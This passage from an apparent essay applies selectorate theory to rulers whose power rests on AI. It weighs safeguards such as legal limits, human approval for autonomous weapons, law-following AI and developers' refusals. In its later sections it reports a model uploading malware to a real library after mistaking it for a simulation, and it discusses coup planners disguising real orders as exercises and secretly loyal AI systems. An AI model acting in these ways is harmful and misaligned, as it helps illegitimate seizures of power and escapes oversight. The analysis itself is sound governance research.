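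The calculation also assumes that only public goods become cheaper. If AI cut the cost of private luxuries by the same factor of 1,000, the ruler would divide her budget as she did before. Her $101,000 for public goods would buy 1,000 times as many units, but that is about a tenth of what the leader with 500,000 supporters provided at the old prices.

### Why freedom may not become cheaper

AI seems most likely to reduce the price of services that depend on skilled work and are easy to copy, such as medical advice, teaching, translation and epidemic forecasts. Roads and clean water also need land, materials and energy, so AI might reduce their cost less, at least until robots can do much of the construction.

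The freedoms of assembly, speech and the press are different because they are, as Melnick and colleagues put it, "relatively costless to provide". If money were the main obstacle, we would expect rulers with small coalitions to offer these freedoms generously. They usually don't, probably because these freedoms help people organise against their rulers.

*When is a State Predatory?* (Robinson 2001) applies similar reasoning to public investment in general. In its model, investment makes society more productive but also helps people outside the ruling group contest power, so a ruler may refuse to invest. Refusal is more likely where holding power is very lucrative and natural resources are plentiful. A ruler who owned a highly profitable automated economy might be in much the same position as one with oil.

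We can treat this political danger as part of the price. Suppose a unit of press freedom costs the government $1, but the ruler would pay $999 to avoid the trouble it might cause her. She then acts as if it cost $1,000, and AI could reduce that by at most $1. For the same reason, she might pay for AI tutors in mathematics but not in history.

AI could make legal protection cheaper to provide by reducing the cost of legal advice and helping courts work through their backlogs. But a fair court might still threaten the ruler's power by cancelling a supporter's monopoly or convicting him of theft, which would take away the private goods that keep him loyal. It might also rule against the ruler herself. Even if an AI judge could produce judgments at very little cost, it would protect people from her only if she obeyed them.

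Providing public goods could also become less politically risky if the ruler became completely secure. If nobody could overthrow her, she would have nothing to fear from a newspaper, so Robinson's reason for withholding public goods would no longer apply. But she would have to be certain of her safety, and she would also have no need to allow the newspaper.

### The ruler's own aims

With ten supporters, the ruler spends $101,000 on public goods to stay in power and keeps $990 million. If she gave the public 10 per cent of that surplus, it would receive $99 million, about 1,000 times that $101,000. Even a ten-thousandth of her surplus would roughly double public spending. Small differences between rulers' values could therefore matter far more than the difference between ten supporters and 100, which is worth only about $1 million to the public.

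Still, $99 million is about a tenth of what the leader with 500,000 supporters had to spend. To match that leader, the ruler and her successors would have to give up about 99 per cent of their surplus every year.

A selfish ruler might also buy public goods for her own use, since she breathes the same air and can catch the same diseases as everyone else. The 2002 model leaves this out. If a ruler with no supporters had the tastes assumed in the illustration, she would spend about $1 million of her $1 billion on public goods for herself, probably including disease control but not free elections. That is ten times what a ruler with ten supporters would spend on public goods to satisfy them.

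According to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, successful leaders put political survival first, control over revenue second, and good works a distant third. Many autocrats used the money they did not need for survival to enrich themselves. Transparency International alleged that Suharto of Indonesia stole up to $35 billion, and Mobutu built an airport in his home town that could handle the Concorde he rented.

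Lee Kuan Yew and Deng Xiaoping, the civic-minded autocrats mentioned earlier, are in their "hall of fame". Nikita Khrushchev belongs in their "hall of shame", for leaders who meant well and failed. In 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in producing meat, milk and butter. Local officials were afraid to disappoint him and promised more than their farms could produce. To meet the quotas, farmers slaughtered breeding cattle or bought meat from state shops and sold it back to the state as their own. Food prices rose sharply, and 22 people died in the protests that followed.

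Khrushchev apparently had no plan to profit from the policy, but nobody who understood farming could safely tell him it was failing. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that, without free elections and a free press, even a well-meaning ruler has to rely on what she and her advisers think is best. AI might give her more accurate production figures than frightened officials do, but it would be less useful for learning what people want if they were afraid to say so.

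The way people win power may also make generous rulers unusual. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that anyone unwilling to be brutal is unlikely to last as an autocrat. A ruler who no longer needed supporters might still have the brutal character that helped her beat her rivals. But some autocrats hoard money as insurance against a crisis or a life in exile. A ruler who could not lose power would need less insurance, so the habits of past kleptocrats may not be a good guide to hers.

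Root, in *Political Virtue and Economic Leadership*, gives another reason to doubt that good intentions explain success. He compares Lee with Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines and looks for the source of their incentives in their countries' vulnerability, security and resources. If Lee governed well partly because Singapore was small, vulnerable and had no natural wealth, his record tells us little about how a ruler made rich and secure by AI would govern.

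### A committee with no outside supporters

Now suppose that five people besides the leader can remove her by majority vote, and that AI does all the work they once needed outsiders to do. W is three and S is five, which just satisfies the model's requirement that W be no more than about half of S.

The leader spends 4.7 per cent of her revenue, or about $47 million. Only 0.3 per cent of this, about $142,000, goes to public goods. Her three supporters get nearly $16 million each, and the other two committee members get no private rewards. She spends almost five times as much as a ruler who needs one supporter out of a million, but her spending on public goods is only about $132,000 higher. The rest of the increase goes to her supporters.

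The result is different if all five rule jointly, with no separate leader, and need nobody else's support. They could each take $200 million of the $1 billion. Selectorate theory gives no reason to expect them to provide more for the public than a sole ruler with no supporters would, so any gain to outsiders would have to come from the members' own values or from bargains among them, neither of which the model includes.

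Having more rulers could raise or lower public spending on goods for their own use, depending on whether they could make a deal and keep it. If the five had the same tastes as before and agreed to share the cost, they would spend about $5 million, five times as much as a sole ruler would. If each decided alone and hoped the others would pay, they would spend only about $200,000 in total.

The effect of rulers' values depends on whether they divide the budget or vote on it together. Suppose that one potential ruler in five would give the public 10 per cent of whatever she controlled, and the rest would give nothing. A sole ruler would give nothing in 80 per cent of cases. If five rulers each controlled a share of the budget, the public would get nothing in only 33 per cent of cases, though it would still receive $20 million on average. If the five voted on the whole budget, most of them would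 be generous in only about 6 per cent of cases.

If four potential rulers in five were generous, the committee's vote would raise the chance of a generous decision from 80 per cent with a sole ruler to 94 per cent. This assumes that the members' values are independent. Five people who had seized power together would probably have more in common than that, so the committee would behave more like one person.

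### Does the theory hold for coalitions this small?

Some commentators on AI apply selectorate theory directly and conclude that, as rulers need fewer people, governments will favour ever smaller groups over everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but their argument depends on a state's need for its whole population rather than on the size of a winning coalition, so it could be right even if selectorate theory were wrong.

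MacAskill also worries about a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence. Among other measures, he recommends trying to ensure that the politicians and company heads with the most power over its development are responsible, competent and accountable. This advice makes sense if a ruler's own aims could decide how the public fares. But the theory suggests that accountability would matter more than good character, since a responsible person might change her mind or have a worse successor.

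The main objection to applying selectorate theory here is that nobody has tested it on coalitions this small. Neither of the indexes described earlier counts essential supporters. *The Dictator's Handbook* treats Iran as a small-coalition government, but estimates that it could have several thousand essential supporters and uses 100,000 as a deliberately generous figure. A coalition of ten would be hundreds of times smaller than the lower estimate.

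The mathematics also becomes less reliable when the coalition has only a few members. Melnick and colleagues treat the coalition as a continuous mass of people so they can replace individual luck with averages. They say a large finite number of supporters would give similar results, but that does not cover a group of three, where one supporter's illness or quarrel with the ruler could change the outcome.

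The 2002 assumption that the leader supplies some of both kinds of good also becomes harder to satisfy. She is sure to supply some public goods if a supporter values the first small amount more than p/W times as much as a little more private reward. If p is 1,000, that multiple is 0.002 with 500,000 supporters, so almost any useful public good would qualify. The multiple rises to 100 with ten supporters and 1,000 with one.

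The square-root function always meets this condition because it makes the first bit of any good extremely valuable. With a function that doesn't meet it, a ruler with ten supporters might provide no public goods. With the logarithmic function discussed earlier, she would still put half her benefits budget into them. The $101,000 in the illustration therefore depends partly on the choice of function, and we could not determine from any existing data on governments which function is right for a coalition of ten.

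## Who would resist a shrinking coalition, and could it be kept large?

In selectorate theory, almost everyone except the leader loses when a large winning coalition shrinks. When a small coalition shrinks further, the members who keep their places may gain. Resistance is therefore most likely while the coalition is large. Laws and technical safeguards could help keep it large, but only if the ruler cannot remove them.

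### Who wants which institutions?

In their 2002 article, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues ask how each group would change the institutions if it could do so alone. The leader wants a small winning coalition (W) and a large selectorate (S), because she can then spend the least to stay in office. People outside the coalition want the opposite, because they receive only public goods, which increase with W and decrease with S. Even people without a vote therefore lose a little from universal suffrage if W stays the same.

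Coalition members always dislike a larger selectorate because it makes them easier to replace. Whether they want a larger coalition depends on its present size. The table shows this using the same hypothetical values as before, including a selectorate of 1,000,000. Welfare, V, is the value a person gets each year from public and private goods together, in units useful only for comparison.

| Winning coalition (W) | Member's welfare | Outsider's welfare | Leader's kept surplus |
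|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,014 | 10 | $990 million |
| 100 | 361 | 33 | $988 million |
| 600 | 247 | 92 | $977 million |
| 1,000 | 257 | 129 | $967 million |
| 10,000 | 579 | 527 | $695 million |
| 500,000 | 992 | 990 | $18 million |

As the coalition grows, its members' welfare falls and then rises. Growth divides private rewards among more people, but it also weakens the loyalty norm, so the leader has to spend more. When W grows from 10 to 100, her spending rises only from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent of revenue, so dilution outweighs it and welfare falls. When W grows from 1,000 to 10,000, her spending rises from 3.3 to 30.5 per cent, and welfare rises because most of that goes to public goods, which members can enjoy without dividing them up.

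The low point in this example is at about 600 supporters. Members of a coalition of 100 would be better off only if it grew past about 3,100, so they would oppose a modest expansion but might welcome a very large one. In a coalition of ten, no expansion up to half the selectorate would benefit the existing members.

These numbers depend on the chosen function and prices. If public goods cost ten times as much, the low point would be close to 6,000. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that outsiders always gain from a larger W when W is at most about half of S. For members, they show only that the effect depends on how large W already is, and they illustrate the curve with a plotted example.

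They apply it to monarchies, where the king and his court at first agree to keep the court small. If the court grows beyond the low point anyway, its members start to want further growth, but the king does not.

### Officials whom AI could replace

An official's attitude to automation should depend on how confident he is of keeping his place. Suppose AI lets a ruler with 1,000 supporters manage with 100. Welfare rises from 257 to 361 for the 100 who stay and falls to 33 for the other 900. An official would have to be at least 68 per cent sure of staying to expect a gain, but only one in ten can stay. Most officials therefore have good reason to resist, though they may not if they overestimate their importance to the ruler.

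If the ruler removed supporters gradually, those who stayed would be worse off until about 340 were left. After that, they would gain from every further cut. The supporters of a ruler who starts with 300 might therefore help with each round of dismissals, even though they could lose their own places in the next.

In a democracy, almost nobody has a reason to help shrink the coalition. If a coalition of 500,000 shrank to 1,000, the payoffs of its remaining members would fall from 992 to 257, and everyone else's would fall from 990 to 129. In this example, a supporter would expect to gain only if he was confident of being among the last ten members.

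But officials' refusal to work threatens the ruler only while the ruler needs their work. Once AI collects the taxes, a tax inspector who objects to an order has nothing to withhold. Many officials are also already outside the winning coalition, so they would have to act together in large numbers to endanger the ruler.

### When do rulers widen or narrow the coalition?

Leaders prefer a small coalition but sometimes enlarge it to stay in power. *Political Succession* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2017) extends selectorate theory to include coups, mass uprisings, and shocks to the leader's health, the economy and state revenue. In its model, a threatened leader can purge her supporters, democratise, or provide more public goods or private benefits.

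A ruler's best response depends on whether she fears a revolt or a coup. Enlarging the coalition commits her to more public goods, which gives the public less reason to revolt. A purge works better against a coup because it removes disloyal insiders and frees money for those who remain.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this in the two-stage 2022 study described earlier, which estimated the risks leaders faced and compared them with later changes in institutions. Their predictors of risk included protests, economic growth, coalition size and the leader's time in office. They also recorded whether the leader died of a chronic illness within the next five years, since supporters become less loyal when they expect to lose their patron.

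In the simpler version of the second stage, an increase of ten percentage points in revolution risk predicted a rise in W of about 0.014 on the 0-to-1 V-Dem index. The same increase in coup risk predicted a fall of about 0.039.

A more detailed version allowed these effects to vary with coalition size. A high risk of revolution predicted expansion in small and mid-sized coalitions but had little effect in the largest. A high risk of a coup predicted contraction mainly in mid-sized ones. Mid-sized coalitions were also the least stable, which fits the welfare curve, because their members may gain whether the coalition grows or shrinks.

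The estimates of risk are weak. Apart from fixed differences between countries, the first stage explains less than 10 per cent of the variation in revolutions, coups and changes of leader. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expected poor predictions because leaders act to prevent the threats they can see. This is plausible, but a model that left out important causes would also predict badly. The risks are also the researchers' estimates of what leaders feared. Some of the conditions used to estimate them, such as economic growth, could change institutions for other reasons.

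### Which fear would AI reduce?

AI seems more likely to reduce a ruler's fear of revolt than her fear of coups. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that crowds have little chance against modern weapons unless the ruler's coalition at least stands aside. In 2019, insiders in Algeria and Sudan removed their presidents after weeks of protest. A ruler who controlled autonomous weapons herself would be less vulnerable to such a removal, because she would need fewer soldiers to stay loyal during protests.

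Illness might also become less of a threat to the ruler's hold on power. Robert Mugabe kept the loyalty of Zimbabwe's army and elite through an economic collapse. They turned on him after 37 years, when his health was declining and they feared that his wife would succeed him. An AI system with no rewards to lose would not have that reason to look for a new patron.

Coups could become harder or easier. Monitoring makes it harder for officers to plot, but automation could let a few engineers or one well-placed commander seize power without many accomplices.

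In the 2022 estimates, whether a ruler widens or narrows her coalition depends on the balance between the risks of revolution and of a coup. Suppose, with invented figures, that she faces a 20 per cent risk of revolution and a 5 per cent risk of a coup. The risk of revolution adds about 0.028 to the expected change in W and the risk of a coup subtracts about 0.020, so on balance she widens the coalition. She would narrow it if AI halved only the risk of revolution, and widen it by more if AI halved only the risk of a coup. The estimates come from governments that needed human soldiers, so they may not apply to an automated government.

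A ruler who feared neither revolt nor coups would have no urgent reason to change anything, but she would still prefer a smaller coalition, and nobody could stop her.

### Laws that limit government use of AI

A safeguard raises W only if the ruler would lose office without the support of the people it empowers. If she would stay in office without them, she may be able to abolish or ignore the safeguard.

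Forethought's 2026 paper *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes several ways to replace the restraint that soldiers and officials now provide by refusing or delaying unlawful orders. It cites South Korea in 2024, when some military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis.

In the United States, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the government could rescind it at any time. No specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the military. Forethought recommends putting limits into law through the defence and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year.

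A president would need Congress to repeal such a law, which makes it much more secure than a directive. But the law adds no essential supporters. It works if courts rule against a president who breaks it and officials and soldiers then obey the courts. If AI systems that followed only the president replaced those officials and soldiers, the law could still exist with nobody able to enforce it. Legal limits are therefore most useful before automation, while a president still depends on many people who might insist on them.

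### Human approval for the use of force

Forethought also suggests requiring several people to authorise the use of autonomous weapons. Suppose a ruler with ten essential supporters needs three of five officials to approve any use of armed drones. If she can dismiss and replace them, the rule would mostly just delay her. Even if only one candidate in five would approve anything she asked, she would find three after about 15 appointments on average.

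If she could not dismiss them, and the drones would not work without them, she might need three more supporters. In the earlier illustration, raising W from 10 to 13 increases public spending from $101,000 to only about $131,000. But a small panel could achieve much more in a democracy if it stopped a president from using drones to cancel an election, because millions of votes would continue to count.

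Forethought's idea of limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command would do more to keep W large. If each person could command at most 100 drones, a fleet of 100,000 would need 1,000 commanders. A ruler who needed the support of half of them, as well as her original ten supporters, would have a coalition of 510 and would spend about $7 million on public goods. That is still less than 1 per cent of her revenue. She might also choose commanders for their loyalty or order engineers to remove the limit from the software.

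Companies can impose similar requirements. According to Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal*, the AI company Anthropic will, from November 2026, require a qualified person to be able to monitor and stop any equipment that its AI controls and that could injure someone. However, Anthropic can change this rule.

### Access for legislatures and courts

Forethought recommends that governments log all their use of AI and keep the logs as official records, so that legislatures and courts can see what automated agencies are doing. Software could send suspicious cases to a congressional committee or a specialised court. The paper also recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers and training to help lawmakers and judges use AI themselves. It argues that AI systems could be easier to audit than officials because they create written records of their work and reasoning.

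Access to records helps people who already have power over the ruler decide when to use it, but it does not itself enlarge the winning coalition. Members of a parliament that can dismiss a prime minister may belong to the coalition, so better information makes their support depend more on the prime minister's good behaviour. The American Congress can impeach a president or refuse to fund a programme, but courts usually need other people to carry out their judgments.

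A ruler with an obedient automated army and her own revenue might survive all of this, and a committee could then document her seizure of power but not stop it.

### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

Another proposal, law-following AI, would have developers train government systems to obey the law as well as instructions. Forethought says researchers still need to work out which laws the systems should follow and how they should recognise a likely violation. A more limited version would only forbid the systems from helping to undermine the constitutional order.

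*Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave and is central to their training. Illegitimate seizures of power have required many people's cooperation, and Anthropic shares the worry that AI could make that cooperation unnecessary. It therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such seizures, even if Anthropic asks.

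Claude must never help with the most severe attempts to seize illegitimate power, and no customer can switch off this rule. In less obvious cases, Claude should consider whether the people gaining power are using fair methods, remain accountable and are acting openly. Anthropic generally prefers that Claude refuse rather than intervene. Claude should act like a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters, but it should not normally take drastic action of its own to defeat the people giving the orders.

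AI systems that reliably refuse to help a ruler hold power unlawfully could stop automation from reducing W. If they worked only for the lawful winner of an election, a president who lost would also lose her automated workforce. She could not bribe the systems to stay, as she might bribe a general. In an autocracy, however, strictly law-following AI would enforce the autocrat's own laws, including any ban on protest. Anthropic partly anticipates this by allowing Claude to consider the purposes that checks and balances serve, even where the law does not require them. But the model then has to make political judgements, which are harder for outsiders to predict or verify.

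Refusal is not yet fully reliable. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, conceded at a Harvard event that Claude does not always follow its constitution. In one case, a model called Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a real public software library because it wrongly concluded that it was working in a simulated internet. Someone planning a coup might exploit this kind of mistake by presenting real orders as an exercise.

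Copies of one model could also all fail to refuse an unlawful order. If each of 1,000 officers independently had a 10 per cent chance of obeying such an order, about 100 would obey. If 1,000 copies of one model all responded in the same way, the ruler would have a 10 per cent chance of being obeyed by all of them.

### The developer as the essential supporter

An AI system's refusals depend on whoever can retrain it. Anthropic tells its models to refuse improper requests even from Anthropic, but it also writes their constitution and controls their training. It has already changed the constitution substantially. According to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), the 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but the new one does not explicitly mention human rights.

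Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Abiri (2026) reports in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that models for the American military need not be trained on the same text. Military models, from which a ruler would most want obedience, might therefore lack the right to refuse.

A dispute in February 2026 tested what a developer could do instead. The Defense Department demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, relying on its contract rather than the constitution. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The military still used Claude in its strikes on Iran the following month, because the model was too deeply integrated into classified systems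 to remove. Abiri concludes that only public institutions can settle such questions, which should not depend on the courage of one chief executive.

In that case, the developer's objection did not deprive the government of the AI. If the developer could have withdrawn the AI, and the government had no substitute, the developer would have had the power of an essential supporter. Selectorate theory gives no reason to expect such a supporter to demand public goods. A company could instead ask for contracts, tax exemptions or immunity from prosecution. As in the earlier example of a single irreplaceable engineer, the ruler might then have to give up almost everything she has without benefiting the public.

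The developer could also become the ruler. Anthropic counts an illegitimate seizure of power by its own employees or by the company itself among the most catastrophic outcomes. Davidson and colleagues warn that a company's head could direct AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, without anyone else knowing. They recommend audits for secret loyalties and advise governments to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

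A ruler who can choose among several suppliers may not need any particular one. If every use of force instead needs approval from three companies' systems, each company can block it, but three is still a very small number.

Forethought's proposal to organise AI researchers would spread the power to refuse more widely. Researchers would individually pledge not to work on certain uses of AI, and they could boycott employers that pursued those uses. This could make a ruler or a company depend on hundreds or thousands of people, though only until AI could do their research. Because these people would all belong to one narrow profession, a ruler might also try to win them over with club goods.

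Abiri would instead let the public help write the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI constitution. The public's version overlapped with Anthropic's own by only about half. A model trained on the public version showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's version, and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks.

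Public drafting could make an AI system's values more representative, but it does not raise W, because nobody needs the drafters' consent once training is over. The public would have more lasting influence if permission to use the system expired unless an elected legislature renewed it. Forethought suggests such a sunset clause for any government-led AI project. The clause would work only if a ruler could not keep the system running after the permission expired.
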